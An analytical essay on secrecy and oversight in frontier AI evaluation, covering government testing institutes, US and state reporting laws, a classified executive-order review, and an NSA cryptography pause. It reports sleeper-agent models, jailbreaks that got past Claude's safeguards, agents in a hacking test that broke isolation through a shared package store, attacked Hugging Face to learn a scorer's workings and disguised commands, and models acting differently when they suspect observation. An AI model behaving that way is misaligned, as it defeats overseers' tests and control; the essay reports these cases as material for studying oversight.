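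Outsiders therefore do not know what the best models can do, how staff use them or how well the company guards them. They also know little about the models' training, which matters for safety. In 2024 researchers built "sleeper agents", models that passed safety tests but misbehaved when a particular trigger appeared. A reviewer who can only prompt the finished model could easily miss such a trigger.

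The labs have good reasons for some of this secrecy. Competitors could copy a disclosed training method. Thieves could copy a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, without paying training costs that were approaching $1 billion by 2025. A detailed account of how testers got past a model's safeguards would help others do the same.

These reasons apply to methods, weights and attack techniques, but they do not explain why a company should hide that a model failed a test or that its security is weak. The research organisation RAND ranks lab security from level 1, which stops hobbyists, to level 5, which could stop the most capable governments. Google stated publicly that its protection of Gemini 2.5 was in line with level 2. The public learned from this that a determined government might be able to steal the model, while foreign spies probably learned little they could not have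 guessed.

### Tests by the British and American institutes

Britain set up an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the United States soon created one within NIST. The British institute is now called the AI Security Institute, and the American one is called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release.

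The two institutes ran their first joint test that autumn, on an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They examined its skills in biology, hacking and software development, and published the results in November, about a month after Anthropic released the model. The American testers reported that, in most cases, publicly known tricks got past the built-in safeguards they tested. The institutes published this unflattering result even though the arrangement was voluntary.

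Confidentiality also had a clear benefit in 2025, when CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. Publishing the flaws before they were fixed would have helped attackers, who could have combined them to take control of the systems the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them within one business day of hearing about them, and the public learned about them afterwards.

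The institutes could not demand a model or delay its release, so only the company could act on what they found. They did not publish a report on every test, and without one, outsiders could not tell whether a model had done well, done badly or never been tested. In 2026 the United States halted its public test reports. AI Frontiers proposed extending CAISI's tests to earlier stages of development, which would have let officials see models before companies used them internally.

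### The nuclear classifier

Because nuclear weapons data is "born secret", a lab needs the government's help to test whether a model knows it. In April 2024 Anthropic began working with NNSA, the agency that looks after American nuclear weapons. NNSA's experts probed Claude for dangerous nuclear knowledge. They then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that its staff were allowed to see, which Anthropic used to build a classifier, a program that separates worrying conversations, such as those about making a weapon, from harmless ones, such as those about nuclear medicine.

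In August 2025, Anthropic reported that the classifier caught about 95 per cent of the worrying test conversations and raised no false alarms on the harmless ones. The conversations were artificial, so the classifier might do worse with real users, who phrase things in ways the testers did not imagine.

NNSA could compare Claude's answers with real weapons secrets, while Anthropic saw only a list of warning signs and the public saw only a score. Anthropic decides what to block. Keeping the list secret is sensible because someone who had it could word their questions to avoid detection, but it means outsiders must trust NNSA that the list covers the right dangers. NNSA at least has less reason to judge Claude favorably than it would if Claude were its own product.

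### Confidential reports to regulators

European and American lawmakers have since made some reporting compulsory. The European Union's AI Act sets duties for companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models, and a code of practice from July 2025 describes one way to meet those duties. A company that signs the code sends the European AI Office its safety framework and, before releasing a model, a report on the model's risks and safeguards. It has to publish summaries only where they are needed to assess or reduce those risks, so officials may see far more than the public. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still obey the act. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, test models, fine companies and order a model off the market, powers that neither institute had.

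California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers catastrophic risk from companies' internal use of their own models, which the institutes' tests mostly did not cover. The largest developers must send summaries of their assessments of this risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from public records requests. The public gets each company's safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. Companies can redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, but the law gives no official the power to stop a release.

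SB 53 also requires companies to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The definition covers the theft of a model's weights only if the theft results in death or injury, by which time the thieves may have had the model for months. The European code calls for a report within five days of a serious security breach, including the theft of weights.

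Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law. The act requires companies to report safety incidents within 72 hours and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee the companies. The amendments removed the original bill's ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. As a result, New York, like California, can punish a company for failing to report a danger but cannot use the law to block a dangerous model's release.

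Regulators who receive these reports still depend heavily on what the companies choose to measure. A 2023 order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, had the same weakness. It required developers to share their safety test results with the federal government. But it did not require them to run particular tests or report particular capabilities (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*), so a company that did not test for a problem had no results about it to share.

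### METR's investigation at OpenAI

Private evaluators can sometimes examine AI models more closely than regulators can, but the company usually sets the terms. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, evaluated GPT-5 in 2025 under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its public report.

METR got much deeper access after a serious incident in July 2026. OpenAI was running a hacking test called ExploitGym, in which AI agents had to break into target programs and retrieve a piece of data, the "flag", as proof. Mistakes in the test made many of the agents' tasks impossible. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they discovered that they could leave messages for each other in the storage of a shared system for installing software. They eventually attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

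OpenAI invited two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on August 26, 2026, reports that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, according to investigators who read their private reasoning. Early coverage, such as The Decoder's July summary of OpenAI's account, said the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the test. But the agents had worked out how to produce the flags within hours of setting up their message board. They wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify anyone who had not used the intended method. This matters for preventing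 a repeat, because locking up the answers would not have removed that motive. Nobody could have established the motive from Hugging Face's side alone.

The investigators had also been able to ask for more. OpenAI first planned a visit of two days. After METR's first two private reports raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited the team back twice and supplied a fuller set of transcripts. In the end the three spent six days on site and had about 1,300 transcripts. Reading them all in that time would have meant:

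1,300 ÷ (3 × 6) ≈ 72 transcripts per person per day

Each transcript was extremely long, so the team relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them and warned that these were often unreliable. About 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated also contained commands that the agents had successfully disguised, though only on a small scale.

OpenAI set the dates and scope of METR's investigation, which excluded OpenAI's own inquiry, its planned fixes and a later break-in to its systems. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. METR could describe the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. METR's private report quoted over 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI cited intellectual property when it limited the public report to 30 of them and removed part of one agent's name.

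METR handled this well by stating at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Readers could not see the missing material, but they knew that METR had seen it and thought it did not change the findings. The secret reviewers of the AEC's reactors and of SKIPJACK never gave the public such an assurance.

In a less reassuring footnote to the report, METR wrote that it depends on good relations with companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It said these considerations "impacted judgment calls" in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but stood by its substantive conclusions. METR deserves credit for admitting this, but the admission accurately describes the early stages of capture. An evaluator that relies on companies to invite it to investigate future incidents has a reason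 to be lenient in its current report, even if it takes no money from them.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI said that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details.

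The three had described the dismissals in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak said he had been told the reason was how he communicated with METR, although "talking to METR" was his job. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, and had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni wrote that he believed they had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

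Outsiders cannot settle this because OpenAI has not said which rule anyone broke or what information was involved. An employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still tell it something he has promised to keep secret, and a lab that never enforced its confidentiality rules would soon lose its secrets. But OpenAI could probably describe the kind of information involved without disclosing it.

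Even if OpenAI was right, the case could weaken later investigations. METR relied on OpenAI's staff to collect data and answer questions, and staff who are unsure what they may say to an evaluator tend to say less. The researchers said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety. Clear written rules on what staff can tell an evaluator would protect both sides, particularly if the evaluator had a say in them.

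### The White House Accord's auditors

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, ten days before OpenAI's statement. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The companies agreed to monitor their models' risks, set up internal controls, bring in outside auditors or evaluators, and have their boards oversee the results. The accord is voluntary and named no auditors, according to Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026). The headline of Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reflects that voluntary status.

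Under dates the White House published in early December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies also aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*), so a company could meet the December requirement to hire one by signing a contract.

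Oddly, the companies must hire their auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards in place. They will write those standards themselves, so a company may pass its audit only because its standards are weak.

The accord does not define who is qualified to audit a model, what makes an auditor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest, according to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*. A firm could help design a company's controls and then be paid to approve them. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits, so she would gain from rules that favour established firms, but her point is easy to check against the accord. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), by another auditor, calls for rules partly to stop careless competitors from undercutting firms that do the work properly. That is a real danger when the company under review chooses and pays the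 auditor.

None of the dated commitments requires a company to publish what its auditor finds. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said company boards would independently review the auditors' reports and that the aim was to give the American people confidence in the technology, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). A report that only directors read can do little for public confidence, although it could still lead a board to fix a problem.

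### Evaluators who work inside the labs

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a stronger arrangement in a September 12 essay calling for slower AI development. Outside evaluators would work inside the labs, partly to confirm that any slowdown was real. At Anthropic, they would see roughly as much as its internal risk staff do, and they could make their conclusions public. Anthropic could remove sensitive security details, legally privileged material and proprietary information, but could not remove a finding because it was unfavourable.

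This would avoid some of METR's difficulties, because evaluators already in the building do not have to wait for an incident and an invitation. Krywko collected several objections in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks that auditors who share an office and go for Friday drinks with the staff will find it hard to criticise people who have become "almost your friends". The law professor Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Both also distrusted the redactions, and Edwards expected commercial and political considerations to decide them.

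Yet Chiodo also insisted that auditors mainly need access to people. An auditor with a million documents and nobody to explain them gets nothing done, he said. His two points conflict, because the closeness that informs an auditor also makes capture more likely. Nuclear regulation offers a partial solution. The NRC keeps resident inspectors at American power plants, but it pays them itself and normally moves them to another site after seven years at most. A lab evaluator would probably need to move much sooner, because the models change quickly.

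Audit teams would also be difficult to staff. Chiodo argued that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, and the labs are competing for the same people.

Models may also behave differently for an inspector. In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, reported that models changed their behaviour on the same task depending on whom they thought they were talking to. The effects were small on average, but models gave AI lab employees more cautious answers. Older models sometimes showed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the change harder to detect. Chiodo wants auditors to sample what a model does when it does not think it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replied that random samples do not help anyone anticipate new problems.

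Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that each frontier developer engage at least one qualified independent evaluator to publish a review of its tests and risk reports. According to The Decoder, the evaluator could not have financial ties to the developer, and a system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from choosing a lenient one. Assigning evaluators seems the most valuable part of the proposal, because an evaluator that does not depend on the company for its next job can criticize it more freely. METR has asked for independent researchers to investigate the most serious incidents, or at least review the companies' own investigations.

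### Boards and regulators with binding power

All these evaluators could only report what they found. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that Congress give a board of technical experts legal authority to approve or reject important decisions, such as training a new model or giving an existing one wider permissions. Developers would have to make a positive case for safety at set checkpoints before continuing. Technical staff could trigger an emergency pause, and they could use a protected channel to dissent through a representative who kept their names secret. Hastings-Woodhouse designed the board for a hypothetical government project to build AI that matches people at every mental task. Giving a board the same power over private labs would raise further questions about property, appeals and which companies it covered.

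Binding power would prevent a board's advice from being ignored, but it would make the board's mistakes or capture more harmful. Project Coast's committee had such power and still failed. A board of AI experts would also have a conflict of interest like the Soviet council's, because many of the best-qualified people work for a lab, used to, or hold shares in one. It would also decide how much risk the public should bear, a political choice that expertise alone does not entitle anyone to make. If the board worked in secret, a company it refused might be the only outsider able to object.

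*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study of how to protect models from theft, compares a regulator with three weaker options. It examines seven American systems for enforcing security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The strongest option is a new government institute that could inspect labs in person, try to break into their systems, fine them and suspend their operations. The study rates this option high for security and compliance, but it would also burden companies the most. Voluntary cooperation would burden them the least, but it scores low on security and compliance.

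These ratings are the researchers' judgments, not measurements, and they concern model theft more than model behavior. The White House Accord is closest to the voluntary end of their range. Under their strongest option, officials would also publicly name companies that broke the rules. A regulator could do this without revealing how to break into any of them.

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for testing frontier models, similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. By September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Such a body could hire technical experts more easily than a government agency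 could. But FINRA can fine stockbrokers and expel them from the business because the law requires most of them to belong to it. An AI body would have much less power if companies could leave when they disliked its decisions.

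## June to December 2026: Classified review of AI models in the United States

On June 2, 2026, President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which set up a private federal review of the labs' newest AI models. The order relied on a classified test and gave the NSA a central part in it. The government spent the summer reviewing models this way, and by September the labs were discussing a testing body of their own.

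### What the order provides for

Section 3 of *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) gave officials 60 days, until August 1, to develop a classified benchmark and design a voluntary framework with AI developers. The benchmark would test how good AI models are at tasks such as breaking into computers, and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, a company could ask whether a model it was developing was covered. If it was, the company could give officials access to it for up to 30 days and help them choose "trusted partners" who would get it early.

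In the order, the 30 days come before the company gives the model to the trusted partners, though several news reports described them as a wait before public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions companies that run critical infrastructure as an example of such partners. Early access is meant to let a bank or power company use the model to find and fix its own weaknesses before attackers get a similar tool.

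The order is unclear about what the NSA's director decides. One sentence covers the benchmark, the threshold and the sharing of results with developers, and the next gives the director "such a determination". The plainest reading is that the director sets the threshold. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, took it to mean that the director makes the final decision on each model. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, thought that the director decides when to share the results. This ambiguity would matter less if outsiders could watch officials apply the rule.

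Nothing in Section 3 of the order authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. Like executive orders generally, it also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a company cannot use it to challenge a decision. Agencies keep their powers under other laws, however, and the government used one of those powers within two weeks.

The benchmark covers only cyber skills, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at designing biological viruses would fall outside it. The Congressional Research Service listed other possible gaps: major developers might decline to take part, officials might define covered models too narrowly, or the review might be too short to find the risks. The SKIPJACK panel had about five weeks to examine a single cipher, and an AI model is far more complicated.

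Hickok criticizes the order but gives a sound reason for classifying the benchmark: an adversary who saw it could work out which attacks the government can detect. Developers could also train their models on published test questions, which would make the scores mean little. Both are stronger reasons to hide the questions than to hide the threshold, since an exam board can keep its questions secret and still publish the pass mark. A precise threshold might reveal which skills worry the NSA most, but officials could describe it in general terms.

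### The testing centre goes quiet

CAISI, a civilian centre, had been testing models for the government since 2024. On June 9, a week after the order, the *Wall Street Journal* cited unnamed sources who said administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its reviews while they put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described this as part of a fight inside the White House over who would review the most powerful models and how much the public would see.

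Budd objected in a June 30 letter to the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. He supported a role for the NSA but asked them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He pointed out that CAISI had published security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which helped American businesses avoid them. If CAISI stopped publishing, those businesses would lose warnings about foreign products as well as information about American ones.

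In the Office of Senator Ted Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), Budd wrote that he was responding to "reports" of the halt, and the footnotes cite the *Wall Street Journal* story. A senator from the president's own party therefore seems to have learned about the halt from a newspaper.

The pause outlasted the 60 days officials had to carry out the order. On November 8 the Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). By then it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's sources also said that officials had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). The centre formally belongs to the Commerce Department, so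 reporting informally to a second office would make it harder to know who had influenced its conclusions.

The evidence for the original instruction comes only from unnamed sources, but anyone can see that the reports stopped. CAISI had published unflattering results about American models in 2024 without obvious harm to security, so the administration needed a reason to make it stop publishing completely. A plausible reason is that models had since become much better at hacking, and a detailed report might show attackers which model would help them most. That could justify omitting some results, but it hardly justifies ending the reports on Chinese models.

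### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed mandatory licensing, the government forced Anthropic's two most powerful models off the market. Mythos 5 was available only to selected users. Fable 5, the version for general use, had the same underlying abilities with more safeguards. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that officials used export controls, which restrict the sharing of sensitive technology with foreigners, to ban foreign nationals from using either model.

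The ban applied only to foreigners, but it included those inside the United States and would have covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic quickly suspended both models for everyone, so American customers lost access too.

The administration said that hostile users might "jailbreak" the models (trick them into ignoring their safeguards). This could well have been a serious danger, because Fable 5's safeguards were the main difference between it and a model that Anthropic gave only to selected users. But British and American testers had already found in 2024 that publicly known jailbreaks worked on an earlier Claude model. Outsiders needed to know how serious this jailbreak was and what the models could do once someone had used it.

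The government restored access in stages. In late June it let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, and on June 30 it lifted the remaining controls. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. His description was political and did not specify which weakness Anthropic had fixed.

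Anthropic promised to give federal authorities its future frontier models for testing before release, and to assign staff to government priorities. It also said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. If a scale like this had been published by June, the government could have announced a score without explaining how the jailbreak worked, and outsiders could have compared it with the scores of other models still on sale.

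Without such evidence, outsiders could not rule out that the ban was a punishment. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Hickok quotes a social media post by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth saying that his department had "kicked @AnthropicAI out of our building—forever". Bove cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. None of this shows that the ban was a punishment, and the quick reversal suggests that officials wanted something fixed. But a government that has publicly quarrelled with a company especially needs to show its evidence when it shuts down that company's products.

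### GPT-5.6 and the summer releases

OpenAI avoided a formal ban. Semafor reported that in June the White House asked it to limit the release of its next model to government-approved users. OpenAI then worked closely with officials before GPT-5.6 came out on July 9. On July 21 Google said that it too had given the government early access to a model, 3.5 Flash Cyber. *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) describes both cases.

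The framework meant to govern these reviews did not yet exist, so the companies were dealing with officials case by case, and each had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to sell shares to the public, which made a sudden shutdown more frightening. It is hard to call cooperation under these conditions entirely voluntary, even though the order did not require it.

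### The framework the White House withheld

Officials showed companies the framework on August 4, at staff-level meetings in Washington. Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic attended, along with some smaller companies. The administration did not plan to publish the framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, which cited three unnamed sources. Only companies that took part in the process would get the details. The White House declined to comment.

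The order required officials to classify the benchmark but did not require them to classify or publish the framework. A framework mostly sets procedure, such as which models are covered, how a company submits one and who examines it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision to keep the framework secret "baffling" and wrote that "we can't have secret, voluntary rules" for the world's most important technology.

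Some of the contents leaked. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, put together an account from news reports and a person familiar with the briefing:

- The framework covers models that are closed-source, state of the art and a risk to national security. The person said that officials had not clearly defined the last two terms.
- Companies should submit models that are nearly ready to launch, not early versions.
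- Officials from several agencies carry out the review, without a single agency in charge.
- During the review the model stays in a high-security environment that logs all access, and even the company's own employees have limited use of it.

If this account is right, the framework's test is "national security risk", which could mean almost anything, whereas the order set a measurable threshold for cyber skills. When a rule this vague is also secret, companies and courts can't argue about its meaning as they could if it were public, and officials can decide each case as they like.

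The review's timing is also a weakness, because a lab may use a model internally for months before it is nearly ready to launch. Nolan points out that an unreleased model had a part in the July attack on Hugging Face, and a review just before launch would have come too late to prevent that. Limiting employees' access during the review helps for a month at most.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, appear to be outside the framework. A practical reason is that nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. But the exclusion also leaves out the Chinese models that worried Washington most, from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Nolan reports a view that it could help smaller companies trying to catch up with the leading labs, because they would face fewer regulatory obstacles. It could also hurt companies that make open models, by pushing customers towards "government-approved"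 closed ones. Companies that work with open weights did not know whether they could submit their models.

Foreign governments were unsure too. When Axios asked whether any foreign government might count as a trusted partner, the European Union would not comment and Britain did not reply. The framework was still unpublished when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. A month later, in *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asked which models the framework covered, who had access to it and whether it stopped labs from sharing models with other governments. Conner called the result a "de facto" licensing system.

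### 132 pages

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued several federal agencies. In early September, Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that the group suspected the secrecy could hide corruption.

The White House science office responded promptly with 132 pages, nearly all of them blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that the pages revealed little except that Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, were involved in the discussions. Deana El-Mallawany, the group's lead lawyer, said that such secrecy was "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse" and for avoidable mistakes.

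The two sides reached an agreement about the records in September. But the National Cyber Director's office later refused to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Hickok had predicted in June that freedom of information requests would not work. The prediction overstated the legal obstacles, since the group was able to sue and get a response, but it was close to the practical result.

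The redactions show how little an outsider can learn by asking, even one who has lawyers and knows which document to request. They do not prove that the framework contains anything improper. Earlier that year, NNSA had blacked out a harmless summary about ageing plutonium, then released the text a few months later.

### The FRONTIER Act

Some members of Congress wanted to move the review elsewhere. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, would put oversight of frontier AI in a civilian-led federal framework. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, argued that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned".

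Civilian control would reduce the NSA's conflict of interest but would not by itself make the review public. The AEC was a civilian agency, and it withheld its advisers' doubts about Fermi 1 from the governor of Michigan. CAISI was also civilian, and it stopped publishing when the White House told it to. The reactor committee's reports became reliably public only after Congress required it in 1957. A law requiring the testing agency to publish a summary of each review would probably do more than one that only moved the testing to another agency.

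Others objected to the power itself as well as the secrecy. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that could be more burdensome than President Biden's rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger regulation, also objected to the secrecy, complaining that a rulebook does not work if only the companies can read it.

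### Weaknesses in encryption

A second secret came out in December. Anthropic and OpenAI had been testing how well their unreleased models could find flaws in encryption. Researchers at each company separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and reported them to the government. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), an Axios article that names no sources, says private talks had been going on since the summer and also involved Google to a lesser extent. The labs had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

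The public learned about this in pieces. On December 2 the NSA urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum encryption, newer methods meant to resist quantum computers. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) quotes a joint statement by the NSA and two other federal offices, which said that recent advances did "not present an immediate and widespread threat" but were part of "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information.

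Both statements can be true, since a danger can be serious without being immediate. But readers could not tell which methods were weak or how quickly they had to act. Earlier that week Anthropic had published research that left it "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics behind two of the new post-quantum standards, and Otto reported the NSA's advice alongside that research. A reader could easily have concluded that the weak methods were the new ones, which the NSA wanted everyone to switch to.

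Anthropic and OpenAI corrected this in a joint statement on December 5 (Anthropic, 2026). They wrote that the secret findings did not affect the post-quantum standards and had nothing to do with the published papers. They said they had consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when" and planned to move their own systems to the new methods in the first half of 2027. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish how or exactly when they made the discoveries.

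Withholding the methods was reasonable, because a description of the attack would have helped people carry it out while banks and websites still used the old encryption. IBM had kept differential cryptanalysis secret in the 1970s for a similar reason. But the agencies could have said on December 2 that the new standards were unaffected. This would have helped defenders without giving attackers anything they did not read three days later.

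### Who stopped working?

The NSA also wanted the companies to slow down. Accounts differ on who did:

- The *New York Times* reported on December 3 that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit any further work to a small team that coordinated with it. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, notes that the story relied on unnamed people and that nobody had publicly confirmed or denied it.
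- Reuters reported on December 6 that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused. Its story, republished as Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), relied on two unnamed sources. They said Google had effectively stopped in November. One of them said that Anthropic had been waiting since October.
- VandeHei wrote the same day that the administration had asked the labs to pause but that it was unclear whether all of them had.
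- The joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI does not announce a pause. The companies defended testing their models' cryptographic abilities before release as "best practice", and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries.

All four could be roughly right if the companies stopped looking for new attacks but kept testing models before release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came closest to confirming this. He said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how such work happened and "who sees what when", because it had a strong interest in encryption. But he did not say that OpenAI had stopped looking for new attacks.

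The Reuters sources also described rules that the NSA was considering. People in the AI industry might need a security clearance to do sensitive work on cryptography. Companies might have to limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in codes, and the NSA might get a first look at any significant discovery. Reuters could not find out whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

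Clearances would be a large change. The government often requires them for secret work it pays for, but has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. Many of the labs' experts are foreigners. One source said officials might classify the work of some foreign cryptographers and then forbid those cryptographers to read it. The government has applied a similar principle to nuclear weapons data since 1946, but mathematics, unlike weapons production, does not require a factory or rare materials.

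Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, said the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the same research. The sources' own figures give some support to this. One said that the pause had already cost Anthropic nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones:

60 days ÷ 90 days ≈ 67 per cent

If those estimates also hold for cryptography, the pause had used up about two thirds of the American lead. Defenders of the pause could answer that spies might steal the labs' discoveries for China, so continuing the research could also shorten the lead. Which effect is larger depends on how secure the labs are, and outsiders cannot judge that either.

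The NSA's voluntary review of research papers in the 1980s was less strict, because authors could appeal against its advice or ignore it. Nobody has described similar options in the new proposals.

### The models that nobody saw

VandeHei's much bigger claim was that the NSA scrutinised unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and occasionally slowed them, in something "like a secret regulatory regime". He said the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models", and that it was not entirely clear why officials kept this hidden.

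He names no model, company or date, so it is hard to know how much of this is new. "Several" might include Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the government did pull back, and GPT-5.6, whose release it tried to limit. If so, the article mostly describes events that were already public. If it refers to other models, officials were deciding which products could be on the market and telling no one that they had made a decision. That would be a deep secret in Pozen's sense, because customers and competitors would have had no reason to ask about a model they had never heard of.

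It would also be hard to reconcile with the order's promise that nothing in the framework amounted to a permit. Officials could reply that companies agreed to withdraw the models, but the withdrawals could still conflict with that promise. After June every lab knew that the government could use export controls against a model already on sale, so a lab might well give way to a private request. VandeHei thought the arrangement was "smart, proactive thinking", so he is less likely to have exaggerated in order to criticise it.

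### The case for keeping it secret

One of the three main arguments that supporters of the secrecy make is that the reviews give the government a head start. A Semafor columnist argued that officials were not hiding a proper safety test, as critics suspected, because nobody yet knows how to certify an AI model as safe ("there isn't a ball to hide yet"). On this view, the real purpose of the reviews is to learn what new models can do in cyber attack and defence, which any government would want to keep private.

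This fairly describes what an intelligence agency would want. But it undermines the claim that the review protects the public, because the NSA may prefer to see a model in use if it is useful for American attacks. If officials are mainly gathering intelligence, they should not let people think that a reviewed model is safe. The columnist also accepted that nobody would trust a secret test of cars or medicines.

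The risk of theft is a stronger argument for secrecy. According to VandeHei, intelligence officials feared that China could steal the labs' work on encryption, and the labs are responsible for their own security. Spies would learn from a published result which lab to target. But secrecy from the public does not protect a lab whose computers are easy to break into. Government reviews can also add to the risk. The Congressional Research Service warned that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems would create another target.

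The last argument is that only the NSA has the people and technical skill to test the best models for these dangers. This is probably close to true for code-breaking, and Budd also praised the NSA's expertise while asking for CAISI's reports to continue. That expertise is a good reason for the NSA to do the testing, but it doesn't affect whether the rules should be public. Its scarcity also makes outside checks more important, because few other people in government could notice an NSA mistake.

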